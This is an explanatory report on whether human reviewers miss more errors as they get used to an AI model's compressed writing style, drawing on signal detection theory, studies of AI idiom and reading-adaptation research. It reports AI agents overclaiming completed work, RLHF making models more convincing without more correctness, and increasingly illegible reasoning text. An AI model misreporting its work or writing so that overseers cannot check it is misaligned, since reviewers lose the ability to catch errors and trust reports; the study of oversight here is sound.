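# Do human reviewers miss more errors as they get used to an AI model's way of writing?

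## What adaptation is, and how to tell worse review from more lenient review

People increasingly check work that AI models have written. Programmers read code from coding agents, researchers read write-ups of experiments that a model ran, paid raters score answers used to train a company's next model, and ordinary users approve or refuse an agent's next action. In this report, "reviewers" means all of these people. Each model or family of models also has an idiom, meaning the vocabulary, phrasing and sentence habits that regular readers come to recognise. The question is whether reviewers who get used to a model's idiom miss more of its errors, and whether they would notice that they were missing more.

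An imaginary engineer works with a coding agent, a program that edits and runs code on its own and then reports what it did. In the first week, the engineer takes ten minutes to review a one-page report. By the tenth week, a report of the same length takes one minute, and the engineer has been catching fewer and fewer errors. Some errors are plain mistakes. Others are overclaims, statements that go beyond the work behind them, such as "tested end to end" when the agent ran only one part of the program. The wording may not reveal an overclaim. In the experiments of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had read less than a tenth of their documents claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them.

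At least five things could have changed between week one and week ten:

- The engineer has learned the agent's language and no longer stops at every other phrase.
- The engineer trusts the agent more. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of AI, and one of them said: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."
- The engineer is tired. Another interviewee connected inattentive use with tiredness and slouching.
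- The engineer has lost some skill at programming after ten weeks of writing little code by hand ("my coding skills are getting rusty", as a third interviewee put it).
- The agent has improved. Its reports contain fewer errors, so there are fewer to catch.

Adaptation here means only that a reader, through exposure, comes to understand a model's idiom quickly and find it normal. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng discusses both changes in readers of "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Claude Code and other coding agents. He says that readers who know the style understand an agent's output immediately instead of asking for simpler wording, and that expressions like "byte-identical" begin to feel natural in their own speech. His account describes the change well, but it is one person's observation and isn't based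 on measurements.

By this definition, a reader can adapt without getting worse at checking. An engineer who doesn't have to work out what "gated on" means may have more attention left for asking whether the test ran at all. But adaptation is hard to separate from the rival explanations because they usually occur together. Ten weeks with an agent can teach a reader its vocabulary, increase their trust in it and leave their own skills out of practice.

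The answer matters for training as well as for the work being reviewed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs like the ones they preferred. If the raters miss an error, the training rewards the output that contains it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites earlier work in which RLHF made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness.

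### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

The engineer's team can't tell from a count of caught errors whether the engineer's reviewing has changed. If the agent now makes half as many errors, an engineer who is as good as before will catch half as many.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions on noisy evidence, offers something better. Imagine that every report arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty reports arouse more than sound ones on average, but both kinds vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The reviewer sets a cut-off somewhere on the scale and flags whatever lies above it. Flagging a real error is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and flagging sound work is a false alarm. Write H for the share of faulty reports that the reviewer flags and F for the share of sound reports that the reviewer flags. Then:

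d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of the curve lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, or how well the reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, however strict or lenient they are. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves, or how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging something. A higher c means a more lenient reviewer. (Textbooks call a high c "conservative", because the observer is reluctant to say yes. When yes means "this is faulty", the reluctance is leniency towards the work.)

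Measuring how well reviewers detect errors requires both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F). *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a memory test in which someone says yes to all 25 of the faces they saw earlier. From this perfect score alone, we can't tell whether the person remembers the faces or says yes to everything. A reviewer who flags every report will likewise catch every error. Averaging the rates of correct yes and correct no answers doesn't solve the problem either. Wixted compares a person with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 to another with H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. Their averages are 84% and 74% correct, yet d′ is about 2 for both people, who differ only in how readily they say yes.

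*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this framework for people who oversee AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Correcting an error counts as a hit, and changing a true statement counts as a false alarm.

In week one, the engineer's H is 0.80 and F is 0.20. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. By week ten H has fallen to 0.60, so the engineer misses 40% of errors instead of 20%. Whether the engineer has become worse at spotting errors, more lenient, or both depends on F. The last column of the table assumes 100 reports, 10 of them faulty.

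| | H | F | d′ | c | What the engineer flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 8 faulty, 18 sound |
| Week 10, F has fallen | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 6 faulty, 9 sound |
| Week 10, F is unchanged | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 6 faulty, 18 sound |

If F has fallen to 0.10, d′ has barely changed and c has risen by half a standard deviation. The engineer can still tell good reports from bad ones nearly as well as before, and the change is mostly an increase in leniency.

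If F is still 0.20, the change is mostly lost discrimination. d′ has dropped by about a third, while the engineer flags the same share of sound reports as in week one. The criterion, c, has also risen to 0.29, which on its own would suggest slightly more lenient review, but it rose because faulty reports now arouse less suspicion. Their curve has moved towards the curve for sound reports, which shifts the midpoint between the two curves, and c is measured from that midpoint.

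The difference affects what the team should do. If they asked for stricter review until H was back at 0.80, the lenient engineer would flag about 24% of sound reports, not much more than in week one, while the engineer who has lost discrimination would have to flag 40%.

Leniency can also be the right response to an agent that has improved. If the number of faulty reports per hundred falls from 10 to 4 or 5, an ideal reviewer who weighs a miss against a false alarm just as before should raise c from 0 to about 0.5, because a suspicious-looking report is now more likely to be sound than it was. Even with that higher cut-off, slightly fewer errors get through per hundred reports than in week one, because there are fewer errors to miss. A rise in c is therefore a problem only if the work has not improved enough to justify it. Improvement in the work does not justify a fall in d′.

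A change in c or d′ doesn't establish its cause. Growing trust should mostly raise c and lost skill should mostly lower d′, but tiredness could do either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists deficits of attention, motivation and training among the things that can impair the detection of cues. Adaptation could also affect either measure. A reader used to the model's idiom may need a stronger reason to become suspicious, which would raise c, or may no longer notice the phrase that was the clue, which would lower d′. The estimates are also unreliable when there are few errors, a problem that Peh and colleagues raise for their own tests. With ten faulty reports, the drop from 0.80 to 0.60 amounts to two more missed reports.

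### Why the decline can be quiet

The engineer never sees the table. To calculate H, someone has to know about the errors that nobody caught.

The engineer does get feedback on false alarms. If the engineer flags a sound report, half an hour later the code proves to be fine and a colleague is annoyed. If the engineer lets a faulty report through, nothing happens at first. The bug may surface two months later in another part of the program, and by then few people will trace it back to a sentence in a report. Day-to-day experience therefore mainly encourages leniency, and it also makes leniency look good. In the example above, 8 of the engineer's 26 flags (31%) were right in week one, compared with 6 of 15 (40%) for the lenient engineer in week ten. Colleagues see someone who wastes less of their time, even though the number of missed errors has risen from two to four.

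There is good evidence that people fail to adjust when nobody tells them the outcome, though it comes from research on taking advice, not on reviewing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student.

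In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of them were persuaded by the assistant that had been right every time, and 61% by the one that had been wrong every time. In the second experiment, students weren't shown the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made almost no difference to how much they relied on the assistant.

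Because those two experiments ran at different times, Jones and colleagues repeated the comparison with random assignment and a harder final test, in which the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. With feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded 67% of students to abandon the correct answer, and the unreliable one persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

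The students in the second experiment noticed some difference in how often the assistant was wrong, but it did not change what they did. Asked afterwards to rate how often it had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. A reviewer may do better because, unlike these students, a reviewer has the task of finding faults. But a reviewer who is never told about past misses lacks feedback, as the students did.

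A quick, confident finish is also poor evidence of a good check. Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory study in which 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning one that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants failed to resolve the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they failed to resolve the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they resolved it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the gap does not prove that slower reading catches more. Halfway through the session, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They resolved more silent defects afterwards (51%, up from 28%), perhaps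 partly through practice, but their confidence was no better a guide to whether they had succeeded.

The engineer who now reads a report in one minute feels more competent, and this is partly true, since understanding the language is a real skill. But the engineer would feel much the same if they had also stopped noticing things.

### Whether anyone has tested this

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether getting used to a model's way of writing makes reviewers miss more errors. A direct test would have to vary how familiar the wording is while keeping the errors and the reviewers' reasons for trust the same.

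The closest field evidence is from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Habituation at the Gate*, found that programmers approve more AI-written code as they gain experience reviewing it. The study did not measure the code's quality, and H and F cannot be calculated from an approval rate alone, since the rate rises if reviewers become more lenient or if the code improves. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) analyses how the style of reviewers' comments changes, but it does not count missed errors either.

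Studies of experienced users come closer to measuring missed errors, but they don't isolate the effect of being used to a model's way of writing. In the laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with agentic tools did not predict who resolved the silent defects, either way. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found that when a conversation with a chatbot goes wrong, the failure is more likely to be visible if the user is skilled. This is some evidence against the worry that people miss more errors as they get used to a model's writing. But an AI model assigned the skill labels, partly by how critically users behaved, so the labels are weak evidence of who had learned to read the chatbot's way of writing.

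Researchers have mostly not tested how hard AI text is to understand before readers adapt to it. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions in AI text that are known to slow readers down. They write that the question of whether the text really is harder to understand "has received little academic attention". So we don't know how much difficulty new readers have to overcome, let alone what they lose by overcoming it.

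## How AI models come to write in an idiom of their own

In one coding session that Clark and colleagues recorded, Claude Opus 5 used the phrase "verified red" four times, as in "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original". This means that each new test failed on the old code, which is good evidence that the test can detect the bug. Many readers could not work this out because they don't know that programmers call a failing test red. An engineer could, but would still have to guess who ran the tests and when.

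This is Claudish, although models from other companies share many of its habits. Part of it is vocabulary. "Load-bearing" describes anything that the rest of an argument or program depends on, and "gated on" means roughly "waiting for". Much of the rest is grammar, as in these examples from models' replies:

| Habit | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that makes soundtracks for horror movies |
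| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Inanimate subject with an animate verb | "is_file() swallows that and returns False" | is_file() ignores that and returns False |
| Dropped "that" | "behaviour the old code never reached" | behaviour that the old code never reached |

People sometimes write all of these things too, but psychologists who study reading have linked each habit to extra work for the reader. In a stack of nouns, the reader has to decide which words belong together. The newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" seems at first to be about a squad that helps a dog bite someone. A noun used as a verb makes the reader revise the word's part of speech. Readers also expect a verb like "swallows" to have a living subject, and a subject that isn't alive can produce a brain response that researchers associate with reanalysing the sentence.

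"Behaviour the old code never reached" contains an object relative clause, meaning the noun it describes ("behaviour") is the object of a later verb ("reached"). The reader has to keep the noun in mind until they get to the verb. The phrase also omits "that", so no word marks the start of the clause.

### Comparing models with people

Clark and colleagues measured these habits in 14 models. They class nine as frontier or near-frontier: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are small versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 at different stages of training. Besides the habits in the table, the researchers counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large sample of human text. They also measured the distance between grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its subject, adjusted for sentence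 length.

In the chat setting, 12 of the models each held ten conversations on everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40. In the coding setting, the nine larger models each searched five small public programs for bugs, fixed some of them and answered questions about the fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the human in both settings. In the coding setting, it played the program's owner and saw only the other model's messages, not its commands or code changes, much like someone who reviews an agent's work by reading its reports. In the essay setting, all 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

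Clark and colleagues compared the models' chat with film and television subtitles, and their coding responses with posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The human writing also included 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. All nine larger models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with animate verbs. In conversation, most of them also stacked more nouns, put connected words further apart and used more object relative clauses without "that".

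The human comparison is weakest for coding, which is the closest of the three settings to what reviewers read. The counts of rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects have a human baseline only in the school essays, so the result for all nine models depends on that comparison. Stack Exchange is an imperfect baseline too, because people there write for strangers. The study contains no notes from programmers to colleagues after a long day on the same bug, which might be as clipped as an agent's report.

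In a second method, which does not need human writing, Clark and colleagues used a translation program to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This is meant to keep the meaning but replace the wording. If a habit becomes rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same content without it.

Rare word pairs became less common after the round trip in all three settings, for almost all of the larger models. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that" mostly did the same. Object relatives *with* "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out the optional "that". Stacked nouns and long distances between connected words declined in chat and coding, but not consistently in the essays.

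Machine translation did little or nothing to replace unusual wording with common wording in text from the small Llama models and from the basic version of Olmo, which had learned only to predict text. The effect therefore depends on the source, although a vivid human writer would presumably lose some rare word pairs in translation too. Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger for the version trained to follow instructions and larger still for the one trained to reason. Text from the reasoning version changed as much as text from the frontier models, although that version has only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). So the idiom doesn't require a very large model, and it seems to come from the later stages of training.

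The effects were smaller in the essays than in chat or coding. Each essay was a reply to a single prompt, so Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression. They may be right, but a school essay also calls for a more formal style than a chat, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

The idiom can also change quickly from one version of a model to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across the measures and settings, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, is dated 24 July. Clark and colleagues collected their text from Opus 5.5 on 24 September. An engineer who started with Opus 5 in its first week could therefore have been reading the plainer Opus 5.5 by week ten. If the engineer's reading time fell from ten minutes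 to one, the new model could account for some of the fall. A study would have to keep the model version fixed to isolate the effect of adaptation.

### Why training might favour short forms

A language model first learns to predict human text, and human language is largely a compromise between what is easy to produce and what is easy to understand. Later training adds other goals. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. The reward is the same whether or not a person could follow the explanation. Models can also handle only a limited amount of text at once, so packing more into fewer words is an advantage.

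Clark and colleagues propose that these two pressures together produce the compressed style. They think human raters are less likely to have caused the compression, because earlier research found that training on human feedback rewards longer outputs (though raters' preference for certain words may have influenced the vocabulary).

The researchers could not observe the training of a frontier model, so they tested the idea on a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It received a description of an event in a format for computers and had to express the event in one English sentence. One test event consisted of the verb "mail", the agent "he", the recipient "the kids" and the thing mailed, "a book". "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct, but the first is one token shorter. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a model processes text.)

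Training also covered "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong". A fourth pair, "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", served as a control because both versions have the same length. The score for each sentence was:

R = c × f − λn

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if the format is right and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of tokens. The researchers set λ, the length penalty per token, to 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1.

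The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each event, the model writes 16 sentences and a program scores them. Training then makes the sentences with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Suppose all 16 sentences are correct, and half use a short form with 7 tokens while half use a long form with 8. If λ is 0.01, the short sentences score 0.93 and the long ones 0.92. The average is 0.925, so each short sentence becomes slightly more likely and each long one slightly less likely. If λ is 0, all 16 sentences score 1 and training favours neither form.

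A second setting, β, controls how strongly training holds the model to its original word choices. The measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so this part of the training is called the KL term. When the two forms differ by Δ tokens, the length penalty and the KL term balance at the point where:

ln(odds of the short form after training) = ln(odds before training) + λΔ/β

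The researchers set β to either 0.04 or 0. With β at 0.04 and a difference of one token, the formula implies that the three penalties above zero multiply the odds of the short form by about 1.3, 2.1 and 12. A model that began with no preference would end up using the short form 56%, 68% or 92% of the time. With β at 0, there is no balance point, and the preference can keep growing as long as training continues.

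The trained models behaved broadly as the formula suggests. With the KL term, the preference for short forms rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without the KL term, even the smallest penalty led the model to drop "that" more than 98% of the time in both "that" constructions from training. With neither a length penalty nor a KL term, the models developed no stable preference, and runs ended anywhere between 0% and 100%.

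People vary their use of "that" more with the context. They are more likely to include it when the words after it are hard to predict, which is presumably where it helps the reader most. A model that almost always drops "that" will drop it there too.

Clark and colleagues then tested six constructions that had not been part of the training. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the short and long versions of each sentence.

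| Short version | Long version | Did the preference spread? |
|---|---|---|
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | Yes |
| so we could follow along | so that we could follow along | Yes |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | Only without the KL term |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No |
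| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | Little room to: the original model already strongly preferred the short version |

The model seems to have learned to leave out "that" more than it learned to be brief. The preference spread reliably to other places where "that" is optional, but not to short versions like "a falling branch hit it" or "left early to catch the train", although these usually save two tokens and dropping "that" saves only one. Clark and colleagues interpret the preference more broadly, as a tendency towards compression that carries over to new constructions, but the results fit that interpretation less well.

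The experiment also did not test stacked nouns, nouns used as verbs or inanimate subjects, which are much more noticeable in Claudish than a missing "that". Pressure on length can't explain all of the vocabulary either, since "load-bearing" is no shorter than "important". The researchers don't know how the developers of the frontier models trained them. The experiment does show that a small difference in reward can give a model a firm grammatical habit, even though nobody told it to write tersely and both versions were equally correct.

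### Reasoning text and final reports

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This reasoning text has a different purpose from the final report, which should tell a person what the model did and found. Clark and colleagues analysed only final replies, and in the coding sessions they also left out the remarks a model made between commands. The habits they found therefore appear in text that models write for people.

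Reasoning text can be much stranger. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model's reasoning text was "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. It was usually full of jargon or clipped like a telegram, and in rare cases a passage was almost completely illegible. In one example, a Chinese word meaning roughly "prove" appears in the middle of an English sentence.

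Anthropic also ran about 2,900 automated test sessions per model, in which AI judges scored each model's behaviour. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for "illegible thinking" than the three earlier Claude models in the comparison. Because the judges were AI models, these scores are only indirect evidence of how hard the text would be for people to read.

The most extreme examples came from training. Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts and found that, in a few kinds of task, long stretches of reasoning had drifted into invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The worst case was a card puzzle, where near the end of training the model started in understandable language but gradually became incomprehensible in most of its long attempts. One passage contains "9♥-celled-at-t1-dig", which apparently means that the nine of hearts goes into a holding cell while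 the model digs through the first pile.

The habits in that fragment also appear, in milder form, in final replies. "Cell" has become a verb, and "t1-dig" is a private compound label for a whole operation. However, Anthropic observed that the model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or answered a person. Fable 5 was one of the nine larger models that Clark and colleagues studied, so its final replies still differed from human writing after any such switch. The study did not compare reasoning text with final replies, so it is unknown whether the habits carry over from one to the other.

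Anthropic's pilot users, who tried the model before its release, complained about "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" and said that it volunteered less explanation of its ongoing work. These complaints are useful because they come from actual readers, but Anthropic does not say how many there were or what kind of text they were about. It does say that none of the pilot feedback was entirely new compared with earlier models. For a reviewer, the missing explanations could be as serious as the dense writing, since it is hard to check a step that the model never mentioned.

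By September the reasoning text had become somewhat easier to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the new model's thinking as slightly more illegible than Opus 5's, but less illegible than that of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Its section on pilot use contains no user comments about the writing, so it is unclear whether final reports also became easier to read.

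In the same tests, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed a task less often than previous models did. A reviewer who moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would therefore probably have caught fewer false claims, even if they were still just as good at finding them. The reasoning text was becoming clearer at the same time.

### Difficult features and difficult reading

Clark and colleagues tested no readers, so they can only infer that constructions which made reading harder in earlier experiments will also do so in AI text. This inference is reasonable for readers new to the idiom but less certain for regular readers, because practice probably reduces some difficulties more than others. A reader who has learned what "gated on" means no longer has to work it out, but a long gap between a subject and its verb takes up working memory each time, even in a familiar style. Object relative clauses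 may be somewhere in between, since Clark and colleagues cite research in which readers processed relative clauses more easily when such clauses were common.

Clark and colleagues suggest that more exposure to AI text "may acclimate humans" to its unusual constructions, but add that many of these patterns present "fundamental challenges to intelligibility". They did not test either claim.

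## How readers learn the idiom, and what they gain

People can get used to a foreign accent within minutes. In an experiment by Clarke and Garrett (2004), listeners at first took longer to process English sentences spoken with a Chinese or Spanish accent than with a native one, but the difference disappeared after fewer than five sentences. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo (2023) tested whether listening also becomes less effortful. Their 112 participants heard 31 sentences in a native accent and 31 in a Mandarin Chinese accent, all mixed with white noise. After each sentence, they typed what they had heard and rated their effort. Accuracy improved about equally for both accents, which suggests that the improvement came from practice at the task. Reported effort fell only for the Mandarin accent,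 and it soon reached the level for the native one.

Some of this learning carries over to new speakers. Bradlow and Bent (2008) found that practice with several Mandarin-accented speakers helped listeners understand a new Mandarin-accented speaker, but not a Slovakian-accented one. Baese-Berk, Bradlow and Wright (2013), in *Accent-independent adaptation to foreign accented speech*, trained listeners on speakers from five language backgrounds instead, and the benefit extended to new speakers. But Bradlow, Bassard and Paller (2023), in *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech*, found that after 60 sentences the benefit depended on which training speakers were paired with which test speakers. *The Penefit of Salience* cites research in which French listeners did not get used to an unfamiliar southern French accent in one experiment.

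If readers adapt to a model's idiom much as listeners adapt to an accent, an engineer who has used agents from several companies should find the next one easier to understand, though it is hard to predict by how much. But unlike an accent, which changes the sound of familiar words, a model's idiom changes word choice and grammar.

### Getting used to unusual grammar

"The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid" is grammatical, but many readers stumble at "conducted" because they have taken "warned" as the main verb. The sentence means that someone had warned the soldiers. Replacing "warned" with "who were told" removes the problem, because "who" marks the start of the clause, much like the "that" which AI models tend to leave out. Psychologists call the extra reading time at "conducted" and the next few words a garden-path effect.

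Fine, Jaeger and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid Expectation Adaptation during Syntactic Comprehension*, proposed that readers stumble on this structure because they don't expect it, and that they should stumble less after seeing it more often. Surprisal, a common measure of how unexpected something is, equals log₂(1/p), where p is its probability. In ordinary English, verbs like "warned" introduce such a clause about 0.8% of the time, a surprisal of about 7 bits. In the first experiment, half of the ambiguous sentences had this structure, so the surprisal would be 1 bit for a reader who had fully adjusted. The researchers analysed data from 72 students, who read one word at a time, pressing a key to reveal the next. By the end, the garden-path effect was statistically indistinguishable from the effect for ordinary sentences.

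However, people in these experiments read every kind of sentence faster as they get used to pressing the key, and slow sentences have more room to speed up. The garden-path effect could therefore shrink even if nobody had learned anything about grammar. To rule this out, Fine and colleagues divided 80 people into two groups. One group first read 16 sentences containing relative clauses, half of them ambiguous, while the other read 16 unrelated sentences. Both then read the same ten relative-clause sentences. The group that started with relative clauses had a smaller garden-path effect, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

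Other researchers have struggled to reproduce that difference. Harrington Stack (2016) argued that the study had too few participants and reported failing to replicate it. Harrington Stack, James and Watson later tested 423 participants and found that the effect again shrank with exposure, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Jaeger, Burchill and Bushong replied in *Strong evidence for expectation adaptation during language understanding, not a replication failure* that the new study had a different design, and that its data strongly supported adaptation once a statistical model allowed for this. They also conceded that one of the original conclusions lacked sufficient support in either dataset. *Convergent probabilistic cues do not trigger syntactic adaptation* reported three further experiments that gave readers extra cues, such as font colour, and still found no sign that readers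 rapidly overcame their existing expectations.

The most informative estimate comes from *Rapid Syntactic Adaptation in Self-Paced Reading* (Prasad and Linzen, 2021), which analysed data from 642 readers. The garden-path effect was 14.07 milliseconds per word for people who had first read only unrelated sentences and 5.67 milliseconds for people who had first read 16 ambiguous sentences. Readers do seem to adapt to grammar, but the gain was only 8.4 milliseconds per word, whereas practice alone made the second group 74 milliseconds per word faster on ordinary sentences. That group may also have learned only that a verb always appeared at the same point in the ambiguous sentences.

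These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, so we can't infer from them what ten weeks of daily reading would do. Longer exposure may well have a larger effect. Prasad and Linzen cite a study in which several sessions of reading relative clauses made people faster at reading new ones. The evidence that people learn one particular speaker's grammar is weaker. Kamide (2012) reported that listeners did, but *Failure to replicate talker-specific syntactic adaptation* (Liu, Burchill and colleagues, 2017) did not reproduce this kind of learning.

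The dispute makes review times hard to interpret. An engineer who gets through reports faster may have learned the model's grammar, but boredom or practice at reviewing could each account for much more of the gain. *Learning or Boredom?* (2024) describes boredom as another possible result of repeating the same reading task.

### Learning the words

Vocabulary should be easier to learn than grammar, since a reader can look up a word or ask the agent what it means. In the University of Waterloo interview, Deng describes building a translator for Claudish, with a dictionary of expressions he had noticed. When he looked more closely, many turned out to be established terms from technical fields he knew less well.

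Learning Claudish therefore partly means learning other people's jargon, and jargon can make a claim easier to check. For example, an engineer who knows that "byte-identical" means two files match in every byte knows what to test, and can test it with a single command.

Deng uses such expressions himself and has noticed other people in tech using them. Accents can spread this way too. *The Penefit of Salience* cites a study of students from northern England who went to university in the south and adapted to the local accent, both in what they understood and in how they spoke.

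Using these words could make reviewers less careful. Once "byte-identical" has become a casual way to say "the same", a reader may stop asking whether anyone compared the bytes. This is a guess, since Deng reports only that people use such words.

### Why adaptation might improve review

Reviewers can't properly check a claim they don't understand. For example, a model may write "verified red" to mean that each new test failed on the old code. A reviewer who doesn't know the phrase has to ask about it or let it pass, while one who does can look for a record of those failures. Getting used to the model's writing should therefore help reviewers catch a larger share of the errors in claims like this one.

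Adaptation may also free up attention. Rovetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which people listened to accented speech while doing a second task. Slower reactions on the second task indicated that listening took more attention. Once participants were used to the procedure, their reactions improved faster with a Mandarin accent than with a native one over the first 10 to 20 sentences. This is good evidence that people have more attention for other tasks when speech becomes easier to understand.

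But those listeners could put the effort they saved into a second task, whereas an engineer can finish early. Suppose that in week one, the engineer spent eight of the ten minutes working out what the report meant and two minutes checking it. If adaptation removed all eight minutes of decoding, the review would still take two minutes. A one-minute review in week ten would mean that the engineer had halved the time spent checking. Adaptation could explain the whole fall from ten minutes to one only if decoding had taken at least nine minutes in week one, or if the engineer had also become faster at checking.

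In Rovetti and colleagues' study, listeners rated speakers as more competent as they became easier to understand, although the speakers had not changed. If the same happens with agents, getting used to an agent's writing could increase reviewers' trust in it, so a study that tried to separate the effects of familiarity and trust would have to measure both.

Familiarity may help reviewers spot errors because they learn what is normal for a model. An engineer who has read 200 reports from the same agent may know that it usually names the test file when it writes "tested", and so notice when the name is missing. A newcomer would have no reason to find the sentence odd.

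People seem to judge text against what they expect in a particular setting. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, surveyed students in Vermont and studied 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged a page as containing AI-generated text. Students took neutral, unemotional writing as a sign of AI, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiasm and promotional language. Each group noticed what seemed out of place in its own setting. The researchers did not check whether the judgements were correct, and three editors placed about 70% of the flags, so the study is evidence of how people form suspicions but only weak evidence of how accurate those suspicions are.

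Knowing an agent's habits helps a reviewer catch errors that change its usual wording, but not errors that are part of the habit. If the agent has always written "tested end to end" after running only one part of the program, another false "tested end to end" will look normal.

### Recognising AI text

The best evidence that frequent users learn something useful comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers asked people to judge whether a person or an AI model had written each of several non-fiction articles. For every human article, they had a model write another with the same title and subtitle. Nobody was trained or told which of their answers were right.

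On the first 60 articles, five people who often used AI models for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Four people who didn't use AI models, or used them only for other purposes, identified 57% and wrongly flagged 52%. These averages give a d′ of about 3.3 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others. Yet the second group was nearly as confident, with an average rating of 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39.

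The frequent users then judged 240 more articles, including some by newer models and some that the researchers had tried to disguise. Across all 300, their majority vote was wrong once. In the last round, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1-pro a guide based on the readers' clues and told it to avoid those clues. Four of the five readers still identified at least 86% of its articles.

This is evidence against the simple worry that familiarity stops readers noticing the idiom. The frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the less experienced readers suspected any fancy word. But the frequent users had been asked to look for signs of AI, and they might notice fewer when reading for another purpose.

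The study also doesn't show that exposure produced the skill. Russell and colleagues first found one excellent reader, who edited AI text every day, and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. People who edit or write for a living may have been better at this from the start. At least some of the four unsuccessful readers used AI models, though not for writing. The engineer may be more like these readers, since someone who reads a report to learn whether the code works has little reason to study its style.

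Even attentive readers learned different things. Well over half of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained the name Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five frequent users noticed. What they had learned could also go out of date. One of them identified 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-pro's, because o1-pro used contractions and slang, which this reader associated with people. The same reader identified none of o1-pro's disguised articles.

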